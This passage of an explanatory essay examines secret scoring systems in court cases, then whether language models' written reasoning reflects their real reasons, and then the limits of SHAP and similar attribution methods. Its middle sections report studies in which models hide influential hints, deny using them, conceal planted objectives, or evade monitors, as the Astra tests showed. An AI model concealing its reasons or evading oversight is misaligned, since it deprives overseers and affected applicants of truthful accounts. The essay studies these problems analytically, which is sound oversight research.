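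In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on who decided, and the court doesn't have to determine whether each denial was medically right. When the plaintiffs asked for internal records, the company objected mainly that the requests were irrelevant and too burdensome. It had already produced more than 5,500 documents, and it warned that older files contained health information about other insurers' patients. A company can raise these ordinary legal objections without claiming anything about gaming or complexity.

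On 9 March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave the plaintiffs at least part of what they wanted in all seven categories of their request. UnitedHealth had to produce documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. It also had to hand over:

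- projections of what it would save on care after hospital by buying naviHealth
- records on the performance, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend such care
- the files of its internal AI review board on nH Predict, with the members' names
- the names of the staff involved in decisions to end cover for 300 patients

The judge did not require disclosure of the program's data, rules or source code, or of the medical guidelines behind it. Cofone presents the order as an example of disclosure fitted to its purpose, which fairly describes the result. But the court exempted the code because it wasn't persuaded that the code was relevant to a broken promise about who would decide, not because it had weighed a trade secret against the public interest. Patients who claimed that the program had miscalculated would have a much stronger case for seeing the code.

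UnitedHealth said it could not meet the 30 March deadline because of the volume and complexity of the records, and the judge gave it until 29 April, as Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. On 21 May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of all affected members (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Two and a half years after the lawsuit began, the court still had not decided whether the program had taken the doctors' place.

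### What the appeal figures leave open

According to the lawsuit, as Cofone reports it, patients appealed fewer than 1 in 500 of the denials, and about nine in ten of those appeals succeeded. For 100,000 denials, that would mean fewer than 200 appeals and at most about 180 reversals. At least 99,800 denials would stand without review on appeal.

The patients who appealed were not a random sample, so their results don't establish that nine in ten of all the denials, or 90,000, were wrong. People may be more likely to appeal when their doctor supports them or the mistake is obvious, in which case a smaller share of the other denials would be mistakes. The bias could also run the other way, because the sickest patients may have had the strongest claims but the least energy to pursue them. A reversal also isn't always proof of an earlier mistake, since a patient may submit new medical records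 with the appeal.

About 180 of the 100,000 denials were wrong if every unappealed denial was correct, and about 99,980 were wrong if every unappealed denial was incorrect. The lawsuit's two figures are consistent with any number in that range, so Cofone goes too far in concluding from them that the system was making errors on a large scale. The figures do show that appeals corrected very few denials.

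Independent doctors could learn much more by reviewing a random sample of the unappealed cases. With 500 files, they could estimate the share of wrongful denials to within about five percentage points, not counting any error from disagreements among the doctors. They would need access to patient records but not the program.

### Two earlier rulings on secret scores

American courts had already dealt with secret scores in two well-known cases. Neither court made the vendor publish its formula.

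In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the sentencing judge received a report with COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't contest the accuracy of a score when the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records used in the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it anyway.

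The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not rely on the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must warn judges that the method is secret and that studies have raised concerns about how it rates minority offenders. Researchers have since matched COMPAS's accuracy with simple published rules, which makes the secrecy harder to defend. The ruling's reasoning also has a gap, because Loomis could confirm that the program had his correct age and criminal record, but not whether it had weighed them sensibly or even added them up correctly.

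The federal court in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) took that problem more seriously. The district rated its teachers with a program from the software company SAS that estimated their effect on pupils' test results, and used low ratings as grounds for ending their employment. SAS treated the program as a trade secret, and the district did not check the ratings itself. An expert for the teachers had limited access to the program and could not reproduce the ratings. Even a known mistake was hard to correct, because recalculating one teacher's rating could change everyone else's.

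The court ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to ensure that their ratings were correct. The judge reasoned that if a public body can't use a secret formula for dismissals and still treat people fairly, it should give up the policy, and the vendor's trade secret can stay protected. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of ratings that the teachers could not verify.

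The courts differed mainly about how much the score had mattered. The Wisconsin judges were satisfied that Loomis would have received the same sentence without it, whereas in Houston a rating could cost a teacher her job. The Houston court also had evidence that an expert had tried and failed to check the scores. Its ruling carries less legal weight because it came from a trial court and the case never went to trial.

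After *Loomis*, an organisation has a good reason to say that its program only supports a human decision. This may be true, as UnitedHealth insists it is for nH Predict. To test the claim, a court needs evidence of how often staff depart from the program's output and what happens to them when they do. Personnel records are a better source of that evidence than the program's code.

### Who could see what

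Publication is only one form of disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg recommend deciding separately what each recipient should get, which might look like this for a lender:

| Recipient | Information | Protection for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Approvals and refusals by group, error rates and how the lender estimated them, purpose of the system, sources of data | None needed |
| A refused applicant | The facts recorded about her, and the criteria that are hard to fake | The lender can withhold criteria that are easy to fake |
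| An independent auditor | Code, model and test data | A confidentiality agreement |
| A regulator | Full test results, and the withheld criteria with reasons for withholding them | A legal duty of confidentiality |
| A court | Whatever the dispute depends on | An order that restricts access to lawyers and experts, or private inspection by the judge |

Disclosure can also happen in stages. A lender, for example, would first publish figures, and if these showed an imbalance it could not justify, it would have to open its model to an auditor. The EU's highest court took a related approach in 2025, when it ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must submit the disputed information to an authority or court, which then decides what the person requesting it may see.

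Cofone argues, probably rightly, that routine publication of denial rates would have raised the alarm about UnitedHealth years earlier. A higher denial rate could mean that the insurer had begun to refuse care that patients needed, or that it had previously paid for care they didn't need. But the regulator could have asked which was true while the patients were still in nursing facilities, instead of leaving their families to obtain the records through a lawsuit.

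The value of restricted disclosure depends on who sees the material. An auditor paid by the lender may not want to lose a client, and a regulator may not have staff who understand both lending and statistics. Cofone and Strandburg admit that there is no perfect solution and suggest paying close attention to how organisations fund their audits. Access can also be too narrow to be useful, as the teachers' expert found in Houston. Even a thorough audit doesn't give an applicant the reason the lender refused her.

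## When a language model's stated reasons are not its real ones

A language model will write a reason for every applicant it refuses, which an audit may not provide. A bank or an employer can give the model an application and tell it to think the case through before answering yes or no. The text the model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. Many researchers treat this text as an explanation of the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against doing so, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also regarded it as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

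A language model's explanation of a loan decision can misdescribe how the decision was made even if every fact in it is correct. Readers may still accept it, because a paragraph about an applicant's debts reads like a loan officer's memo. A fraud score from 250 decision trees doesn't carry this risk, since nobody mistakes the score for a reason.

### Why the account can be wrong

Each word a language model writes depends on everything before it, including the application and the reasoning so far. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the reasoning can therefore affect the answer. But the application is still part of the input when the model writes "refuse". A detail such as the applicant's first name can push the answer towards refusal directly, or influence which arguments the model writes down, without appearing in the reasoning.

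One possible cause of the omission is that the model has no access to the influence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, admits that it doesn't understand how they do most of what they do. Asking a model for its reasons doesn't open a record of its computations. It produces more text, which may be a good guess or a bad one. (People are also unreliable about what moved them.)

Another possibility is that the model has learned to give acceptable reasons. In loan files and textbooks, the reasons given for refusing a loan are debts and missed payments, not first names. Developers then train models further on answers that people rate highly. This training could teach a model to write acceptable reasons for any decision, regardless of who will read them.

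The model may also omit a reason because of how the reader would respond, and only this kind of omission is concealment. Detecting it requires comparing the accounts a model gives different readers. Most experiments on written reasoning keep the reader the same, so they can show that an account is wrong but seldom show why it is wrong.

### The hint experiment

To catch a false account, researchers need to know the real reason, so they plant one. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding features to a prompt that favoured a particular answer, and found that models followed them without mentioning them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a later version of the experiment, which has four steps:

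1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without help. Suppose it picks B.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the model now picks D, Young counts the hint as having influenced it, and drops all other cases.
4. Another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint as something the answer depends on.

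Other hints claimed that the model had chosen D in an earlier conversation, showed D in an invented answer key, or attributed D to somebody with unauthorised access to the real key.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had tested two models this way in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young tested twelve models whose weights are public. The judge assessed 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Size explained little of this variation, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 81.0 and 56.3 percent. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged the hint involving unauthorised access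 in 79.4 percent of cases, but the hint citing their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5 percent.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the new judge accepted looser acknowledgements. A second judging procedure, which searched for telltale phrases first, raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68.3 to 98.9. A model may also switch to D by chance on a question that is hard for it, in which case there is no influence to report. So the experiments show that models often leave out something that changed their answer, but the measured rates can't be applied to loan decisions.

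Reasoning models usually produce a long working text and then a short answer, and a deployer may show customers only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had given the hinted wrong answer. The words appeared only in the working text in 55.4 percent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave 819 such answers, none of which contained these words, although 93 percent of its working texts did.

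Some of this could be harmless brevity, since the prompt asked for a choice and not a justification. But brevity alone should affect all hints about equally. The models cited the professor in both texts in 58.8 percent of the cases where they followed him, but cited the unauthorised access in both in only about a fifth of the cases where they followed that hint. This suggests that the models have learned which reasons are presentable. Young similarly proposes that the gap is a by-product of training that rewards only the final answer, and not intentional deception.

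These cases still come closer to concealment than the others, because a model that has just written down the hint evidently has the information. But there is no evidence that the answer would have included the hint for a different reader. The word search is also crude, because it counts words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can appear in several pages of reasoning without any connection to the hint.

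*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although they had demonstrably used one. Such a denial is false whatever caused it, and a reader who relied on it would be worse off than one who got no explanation.

### Whether an omission makes the rest unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete but still faithful. A few paragraphs can't describe everything in a calculation over billions of numbers, so they must leave something out. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. If the answer then changed, the text had contributed to it, even though it never mentioned the hint. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20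 percent of the failed cases, and in one setting it changed in 60 percent.

They also had three small models answer each question many times. They reasoned that if a model omits the professor only because it has to choose what to include, it should mention him in some of the attempts. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90 percent. For the other two models it stayed below 50 percent. When the hints were data tags or visual markers, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention for any of the models.

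The 90 percent figure is less reassuring than it seems. A model that mentions the professor in only 13 percent of attempts has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning him at least once in 16 independent attempts, but a refused applicant gets only one letter.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove that the written reasons had no effect on the answer. If a bank wants to know whether the model's arithmetic about a loan affected its verdict, the test with the three dots is more informative than the hint test. But an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know which factor made the difference, and a true account that omits it helps her no more than a false one would.

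The hint test may also be a poor guide to ordinary use, because real inputs such as loan applications don't contain planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and argues differently each time. If it answers yes to both "Is A longer than B?" and "Is B longer than A?", it can't have reached both answers by comparing the lengths, whatever it wrote. Models trained to reason at length did better on such questions but still weren't entirely faithful.

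### Job and loan applications

The same comparison works on decisions about people. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real CVs and changed the names to make the same CV appear to come from a Black or a white candidate, or from a man or a woman. Every prompt warned the model against discrimination. In a simple setting the warning worked, and the groups had almost the same chance of an interview.

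Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. These additions produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. With text from Meta's careers page, for example, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. In the commercial models, the gaps stayed about the same size after the many phrases about diversity were removed from Meta's text, which suggests that those phrases do not explain the direction of the bias.

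Karvonen and Marks searched the written justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found one that mentioned race or gender. They then looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the reasoning for those decisions acknowledged either. A rejected candidate would have read a sensible paragraph about his experience. He could have discovered that his experience hadn't decided the outcome only by submitting the same CV under another name.

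Asking for reasons changed some decisions. When the prompt included Meta's text, three commercial models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no, but no measurable gap if they had to reason first. The gap returned when the prompt limited interviews to the top 10 percent, so an employer who had tested only the version without that limit would have wrongly believed that the gap was gone.

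Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors nobody had thought of. One language model reads a few applications and proposes factors that might matter. A model then writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and the model under test decides on both. The pairs with different decisions are used to test whether the factor matters. If it makes no difference, about as many applications should succeed only with it as only without it. Suppose that, of 2,500 loan applications, 120 succeed only with a formal tone and 30 succeed only without one. The imbalance is far too large to be due to chance, and the effect is (120 − 30) / 2,500, or 3.6 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues call such a factor unverbalized if the model under test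 cites it as a justification in no more than 30 percent of its responses to the pairs with different decisions.

One study tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed between paired applications. In two applications that differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Two Gemma 3 models favoured applicants who wrote formally or had good English, by 3.3 to 4.8 points. In hiring and lending, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender.

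An uncited factor isn't necessarily unfair, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgement to whoever uses the method. Rewriting an application can also change more than the intended detail. A quality check removed 42 percent of the proposed factors for this reason and probably missed others. But the statistical thresholds were strict, so the method probably overlooked smaller biases.

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was much more talkative about demographics. It brought up one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan cases it sometimes noted such a factor and called it irrelevant to the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues count this as citing the factor, because the reader at least learns that it came up. But if the factor did change the decision, the remark is a false denial, so a model that talks more about race isn't always more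 faithful about it.

Neither study varied who would read the model's explanation, so neither shows that a model was concealing anything. Arcuschin and colleagues observe that the gap between stated and real reasons undermines oversight whether or not the omission is deliberate. But an employer is concealing what it knows if it has run the paired test, found the bias and still sends rejected candidates the model's paragraph about their experience.

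### Looking inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also intervened in the calculation itself, using openly released models. While a model reads a CV, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, v. They averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference as a direction, u, along which the model separates the two groups. They did the same for gender. For every new CV they measured its position along u and moved it to the midpoint between the groups, b:

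v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the group averages lie at 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, and a CV at 5.5 moves down by 1.5. Every CV then sits at 4, so this measure no longer differs between the groups in later steps. The gaps in interview rates fell to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

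This is strong evidence that the models represented race and that the representation affected their decisions. It doesn't show concealment, because the edit doesn't test whether a model's account of its decision changes depending on who reads it. For the employer, the finding shows opacity, which the edit partly remedies. It doesn't establish what happened with the 63 CVs, because Claude 4 Sonnet made those decisions and was not one of the edited models.

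Addition is a simpler case because anyone can check the result. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced which internal signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to its outputs. The model added two numbers by a different method from the one it described when asked. Its training text contains many explanations of how to add, but none describes the procedure this network learned, so the model can describe addition fluently without any information about its own method. The mismatch shows opacity but no sign of concealment, since no reader would have objected to the true account.

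Models may have better access to some of their processing than to the rest. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported finding a part of a model's processing that the model can describe, located within a band of its middle layers. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes only a small share of its activity widely available, including for speech. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache discuss whether the comparison extends to consciousness, a question that a refused applicant can leave aside.

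The finding is useful to her because "the model has no access" may be true of some influences and false of others. It mainly concerns opacity, since it separates what a model could report from what it couldn't, but it could also help to detect concealment. If a factor such as religion was in the reportable part while the model was deciding, and the written reasoning left it out, lack of access would be a poor excuse. An inspector would still have to determine whether the omission was a learned habit or was aimed at the reader.

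Auditors can practise on models with deliberately hidden objectives or biases, because then they can count what they miss. Young cites work by Marks and colleagues as showing that hidden objectives can persist even under careful monitoring. Arcuschin and colleagues ran a smaller exercise of this kind. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants and, in 40 tests, to keep this out of its reasoning. Using paired applications, they identified 34 of the 40 hidden biases and the correct direction of each, without access to the model's internal numbers.

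The models in these exercises conceal an objective because they were instructed to, and the exercises measure how well auditors detect the concealment. They can't measure how often models hide an objective that nobody gave them, because the objective in each exercise was planted.

### When the answer depends on the written steps

A model can use a hint such as "the professor believes it is D" without writing anything down. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, suspected that this was why the hint experiments gave such bad results. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email reveals that the answer is four more than the solution to a brainteaser, so the model has to solve the brainteaser to use the clue. METR attached the clues to mathematical problems with whole-number answers that the model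 had got wrong in all ten attempts, so a correct answer was almost certainly due to the clue.

METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. It found three in which the reasoning may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those could have been labelling errors. METR's standard here is looser than Young's, because a text that works through the clue's arithmetic passes even if it gives a false source for the numbers, such as a dream. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful, even on complex clues.

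METR also gave another model only the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and had it guess whether a clue had been involved. It flagged 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue and 3.8 percent of those without. If 10 runs in 1,000 used a clue, it would flag all or nearly all of them, plus about 38 that didn't. That is accurate enough to choose which runs a person should read, but a flag alone doesn't prove that a run used a clue. The setting was somewhat artificial, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to ignore the clues until METR wrote a prompt to make the models use them.

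These results fit with the hiring studies. A model can accept or reject a CV without writing out any reasoning, and in some of Karvonen and Marks's tests it simply answered yes or no. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on demanding tasks than in CV screening, where plausible justifications are easy to produce. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025), a short article for general readers, makes a similar distinction in medicine. A model may need written steps to diagnose a mysterious illness, but may explain an obvious abnormality on an X-ray only out of habit. A model that refuses a loan in a single pass usually doesn't need written steps either, so METR's reassuring figures are of little help to the applicant.

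A model's written reasoning can help developers detect when it is planning something complicated, but it has become less reliable for this purpose. Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that monitorability had fallen compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack, the accompanying documentation called the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

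OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. The tests therefore show that Astra can evade monitoring when told to, but they are weak evidence that it does so unprompted. Still, they make a chain of thought with no sign of misconduct less reassuring than it was, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

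Astra's looped architecture raises a separate concern. It sends the internal numbers through the same layers several times, which allows more calculation before the model writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. The experts fear that models would become opaque because of their design, even if they concealed nothing. METR's findings would then also apply to fewer tasks, because a model that can solve the brainteaser internally does not need to write out the steps.

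## How explanations are computed after the fact, and what they can establish

A post-hoc method submits altered versions of an application to the decision function f(x) and computes an explanation from the scores. The model doesn't have to generate the explanation, so the method also works for decision trees, which produce no text. Because the method runs the actual function, it measures how that function behaves, whereas a language model's account of its own reasons may be a guess. But different post-hoc methods measure different things, and an applicant can easily mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another.

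### Slopes and straight lines

Gradient methods calculate the slope of f at the applicant's position, which is how fast the score changes when one fact about her changes by a tiny amount and the rest stay the same. Slopes suit neural networks, whose scores usually change smoothly, but they are useless for the two-fact loan formula. The refused applicant has a steady income and no savings, and her score stays at 0.5 until her savings reach 10 thousand. The slope at zero savings is therefore 0, although savings are what she lacks. A variant called integrated gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from a reference case to the applicant.

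LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, generates cases similar to the applicant's, gets the model's score for each and finds the weighted sum of the features that best fits those scores. The weights are the explanation. If savings have a weight of 0.03 per thousand, then among the generated cases the score rises by about 0.03 for every extra thousand in savings.

### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, is one of the most widely used methods of feature attribution. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team members, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a comparison group.

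The calculation starts by asking what the average score would be if only some facts about the applicant were fixed. For a set S of features, v(S) is the average of f when the features in S have her values and all the others have values drawn from the comparison group:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Adding feature j to the set changes this average by v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). The size of the change can depend on which features are already in the set, so SHAP averages over every order in which one could add them. With d features, the attribution for feature j is

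Φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain j. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Suppose the refused applicant's comparison group consists of four equally likely profiles, with or without a steady income and with savings of 0 or 15 thousand. Their scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0.

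| Fixed at the applicant's values | Scores to average | v |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Savings | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Income and savings | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Fixing income first raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.75, a gain of 0.25. Fixing it after savings raises the average from 0.35 to 0.50, a gain of 0.15. Income's attribution is the mean of these gains, +0.20. Savings lower the average by 0.15 if fixed first and by 0.25 if fixed second, so their attribution is −0.20. The two attributions add to zero, which is correct because her score of 0.50 equals the average score.

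The result accurately describes how she compares with this group. Her income raised her score and her lack of savings lowered it. But savings of 10 thousand would raise her score by 0.5, not by the 0.20 that the attribution subtracts for her lack of savings. The attribution also doesn't include the 10 thousand figure.

The number of feature sets to average over doubles with each added feature, from four with two features to 4,096 with twelve, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample. The usual version of SHAP also combines the applicant's facts with other people's, even when the result makes no sense. It may run the model on a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The model's scores for people who can't exist then affect the explanation, which gives a dishonest provider a way to manipulate it.

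### Several answers for one applicant

The methods give different results for the refused applicant even though all of them calculate correctly. SHAP assigns savings −0.20, while the gradient for savings is 0. LIME's result depends on the range of its generated cases. The weight for savings is 0 if none of these cases has more than 5 thousand in savings, and about +0.03 per thousand if they have a steady income and savings of either 0 or 15 thousand. If the analyst compares the applicant only with the one profile that the bank approves, SHAP instead assigns 0 to income and −0.50 to savings.

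Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explained much of this variation by showing that eight popular methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and a common form of SHAP, all approximate the model with a simpler function near the case in question. The methods differ in how they define "near" and how they measure the approximation's error. Krishna and colleagues drew attention to such disagreements the same year. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers what these disagreements mean for laws that require an explanation. A company free to choose the method and the comparison group can often choose the reason it gives.

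An analyst can't easily settle such a disagreement by testing which explanation is more faithful, since Shanklin and colleagues found that the tests also give conflicting results. The analyst can more usefully start by deciding what the applicant wants to know. If she wants to know how saving more would affect her score, the analyst can check whether a method answers that question.

### Two loan models with the same explanation

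Suppose a second bank uses the same loan formula but counts savings only if they are between 14 and 16 thousand. We can call its rule the window model, and the original rule, which counts savings of 10 thousand or more, the floor model. No bank would write the window model on purpose, but a learning algorithm could produce something like it if a few borrowers in the old data with savings of about 15 thousand happened to repay.

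The two models give the same scores on the four profiles in the comparison group, because everyone in it has savings of either 0 or 15 thousand. SHAP uses no other scores for this applicant, so both banks give her +0.20 for income and −0.20 for savings. If she then saves 10 thousand, the floor model scores her at 1.0 and approves the loan, while the window model leaves her at 0.5 and refuses it.

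A comparison group that included somebody with 10 thousand would expose this particular difference. But a larger group doesn't solve the problem in general, because a model's behaviour in one place can cancel out its behaviour in another. This is easiest to see with a model that uses only savings. SHAP then has a single feature to credit, and its attribution is simply the applicant's score minus the average. Take an applicant with 10 thousand and a comparison group of three people:

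| Savings (thousand) | Score if more savings help | Score if more savings hurt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 (the applicant's savings) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attribution for savings | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The attribution is +0.2 in both columns, but an applicant who took it to mean "save more" would be right about one model and badly wrong about the other.

### The impossibility theorem

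*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with every method that has two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average score. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their supporters often cite these as advantages.

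The proof works much like the table. In a model that uses only savings, the two properties together require the attribution for savings to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. A counterexample can therefore give the model any behaviour near the applicant, then adjust its scores for people whose savings are far from hers to produce the average that a given attribution requires. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution.

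To state what a user can learn, they treat her question as a hypothesis test. She has two claims about the model, for example that more savings raise her score and that more savings lower it. She sees only the attribution and can use any rule she likes to choose between the claims, including a rule with an element of chance. Specificity is the probability that she accepts the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the claim. The theorem states that

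specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for every possible rule. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit. Given an attribution of +0.2, suppose her rule rejects "more savings help" with probability h. She is then right about the model in which they hurt with probability h, and about the model in which they help with probability 1 − h. The two always add up to 1.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The comparison group must include cases outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, though a single training example is enough. The set of possible models must include functions made of straight segments that behave in the required way near the applicant. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and SHAP describes them correctly. Decision trees produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, but the floor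 and window models show that trees can cause the same problem.

A worst case may not represent the model a bank really uses, and Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they take a very simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, to which the theorem doesn't apply. For suitable comparison groups, the sign of the attribution still differs from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

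They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They then tested whether the attributions could predict if raising or lowering the feature would give the higher output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on others, and no method did much better than guessing on the images. The networks were small and none of the models was a tree ensemble, so these results can't be applied directly to a typical credit model. They do show that the failure also occurs in trained networks, not only in functions constructed to demonstrate it.

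People already use attributions in a way the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work on clinical trials of cancer drugs in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the difference in patients' survival between treatments. Effects that cancel out can also produce a value close to zero, and the values alone aren't enough to determine whether that happened in those trials.

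SHAP correctly divides the difference between a score and an average among the model's inputs, but it is a mistake to treat that division as a prediction of what would happen if an input changed.

### Querying the model directly

The bank can find out what would happen by running the application again with different savings, which is less elegant than SHAP but answers her question. Twenty queries, with savings from 1 thousand to 20 thousand in steps of one thousand, would show that the floor model approves her from 10 thousand upwards and the window model only from 14 to 16 thousand.

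Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries are enough for one well-defined task, which is to find out whether the model responds to a feature at all. They choose values of the feature at random within a distance δ, and look for a change in the output of at least ε. They also assume that the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature. With n queries, the probability of noticing that the model responds is

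1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports a response that isn't there. For a 1 percent change in the output, a 5 percent change in the feature and L = 1, five queries give a probability of about 92 percent. The cost rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark on an X-ray, the number needed for more than 90 percent is roughly 20,000.

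The limit L is essential because without it the function could change arbitrarily fast, and a narrow band of refusals could lie undetected between any two queries. A decision tree has no such limit because its score jumps, so a bank that uses trees would need to know how narrow the bands can be. Queries 1,000 apart are certain to land in a band 2,000 wide but could miss one 200 wide. The bank can read the minimum width from its own trees. The applicant normally can't, and she also can't submit twenty applications to search for the bands.

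### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives her the result of such a search. Wachter and colleagues proposed the approach in 2017. If h(x) is the decision and δ a change to the applicant's facts, the aim is to find the change with the lowest cost θ that produces the desired decision y:

minimise θ(δ) subject to h(x + δ) = y

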